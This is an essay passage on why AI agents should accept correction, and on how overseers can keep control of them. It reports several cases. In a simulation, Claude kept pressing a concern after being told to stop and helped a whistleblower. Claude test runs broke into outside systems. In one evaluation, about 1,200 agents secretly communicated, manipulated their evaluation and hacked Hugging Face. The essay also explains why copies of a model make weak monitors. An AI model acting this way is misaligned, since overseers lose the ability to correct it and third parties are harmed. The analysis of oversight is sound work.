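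The constitution's main reason is that training is imprecise. A model could come out of it with bad values or mistaken beliefs and not know it. Its confidence in itself would be weak evidence that it is sound, since a damaged model could be just as confident. Similarly, a man's certainty that his neighbours are spying on him is weak evidence that they are.

A model that resists correction is safe only if its values happen to be good, and nobody can yet verify that they are. Accepting correction could prevent a disaster if the model's values are bad, and should do little harm if they are good, because overseers will rarely need to stop the model and will only occasionally prevent it from doing something good. This argument assumes that overseers are right often enough, and that their mistakes are usually less harmful than those of an unchecked model.

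This resembles a self-binding directive, but a patient agrees to the directive while well, after living through earlier crises. Claude's developer instead writes the constitution and then trains Claude to agree with it. Claude's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the terms are fair, just as a patient's gratitude would be weak evidence in favor of a drug that made people docile.

The overseer may also be mistaken or abusive. April Parks had a court order when she removed the Norths from their home, and Soviet psychiatrists also acted with legal authority. An agent that accepted every correction would have no protection against anyone who controlled it. Ash, for example, deleted much of its memory because a researcher kept insisting that smaller remedies were not enough.

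Under Claude's constitution, accepting correction doesn't require obedience. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong and say so openly, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, or that Anthropic is engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it shouldn't resist being shut down or retrained.

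The distinction between stopping an agent and making it act is useful because an abusive owner who can only switch an agent off can't use it to hurt anyone else, and can usually switch it back on if stopping it was a mistake. But anyone who can retrain the model can train away its refusals, so the distinction protects other people only while somebody is checking on the overseer.

It can also be hard to tell an objection from resistance. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a fictional version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and told it to stop. Claude kept raising the problem and helped an employee blow the whistle. Researchers constructed the scenario, so it doesn't show how often Claude would do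 this in practice.

Many people would side with Claude because the fictional Amodei had an obvious interest in the launch. But a model that had misread the test results would probably have been just as confident that it was right to carry on. It would be safer for Claude to have a legitimate place to take its concern, such as an outside auditor whom the chief executive can't overrule. Patients have something similar when an independent doctor or a court reviews their detention.

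### Where agents differ from people

Engineers can save an agent, copy it and return it to an earlier state, whereas nobody could undo a lobotomy. Overseers can therefore be bolder in correcting agents than in correcting people. If an overseer pauses a healthy agent by mistake, they can usually restart it an hour later, and only time is lost.

The same ability to copy makes some failures worse. A harmful change to a popular model could reach all of its users in a day, whereas a mother's bad habits affect one household. Copies also share errors, so a hundred copies that agree may provide little more evidence than one, and an overseer built on the same model may miss the same problems. Adding more checks that share a weakness achieves little, as the arithmetic of shared errors showed for doctors and relatives.

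AI agents can also do harm too quickly for anyone to notice in time. When tablets cloud a man's memory over several weeks, his wife can usually notice early enough to help, but an agent can finish the damage before its owner wakes up. The test runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, with no person taking part. Any action an agent can't undo, such as a large payment, therefore needs a check before the agent takes it.

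Agents may also persuade their overseers or avoid them. Human patients do this too, as when a man hides his smoking from his wife, but agents can do it together in large numbers. Törnberg describes an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate and organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take a person almost five working weeks to read at ten seconds each.

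Parents can protect a toddler from falling down the stairs because they understand the danger better than the toddler does. An overseer may have no such advantage over a capable agent, and agents are likely to understand increasingly more than their overseers. But the overseer can keep the power to stop the agent and access to evidence that the agent doesn't control. For example, a bookkeeper who can't follow any of the agent's reasoning can still see that a payment has gone to an unfamiliar account if the bank tells her directly.
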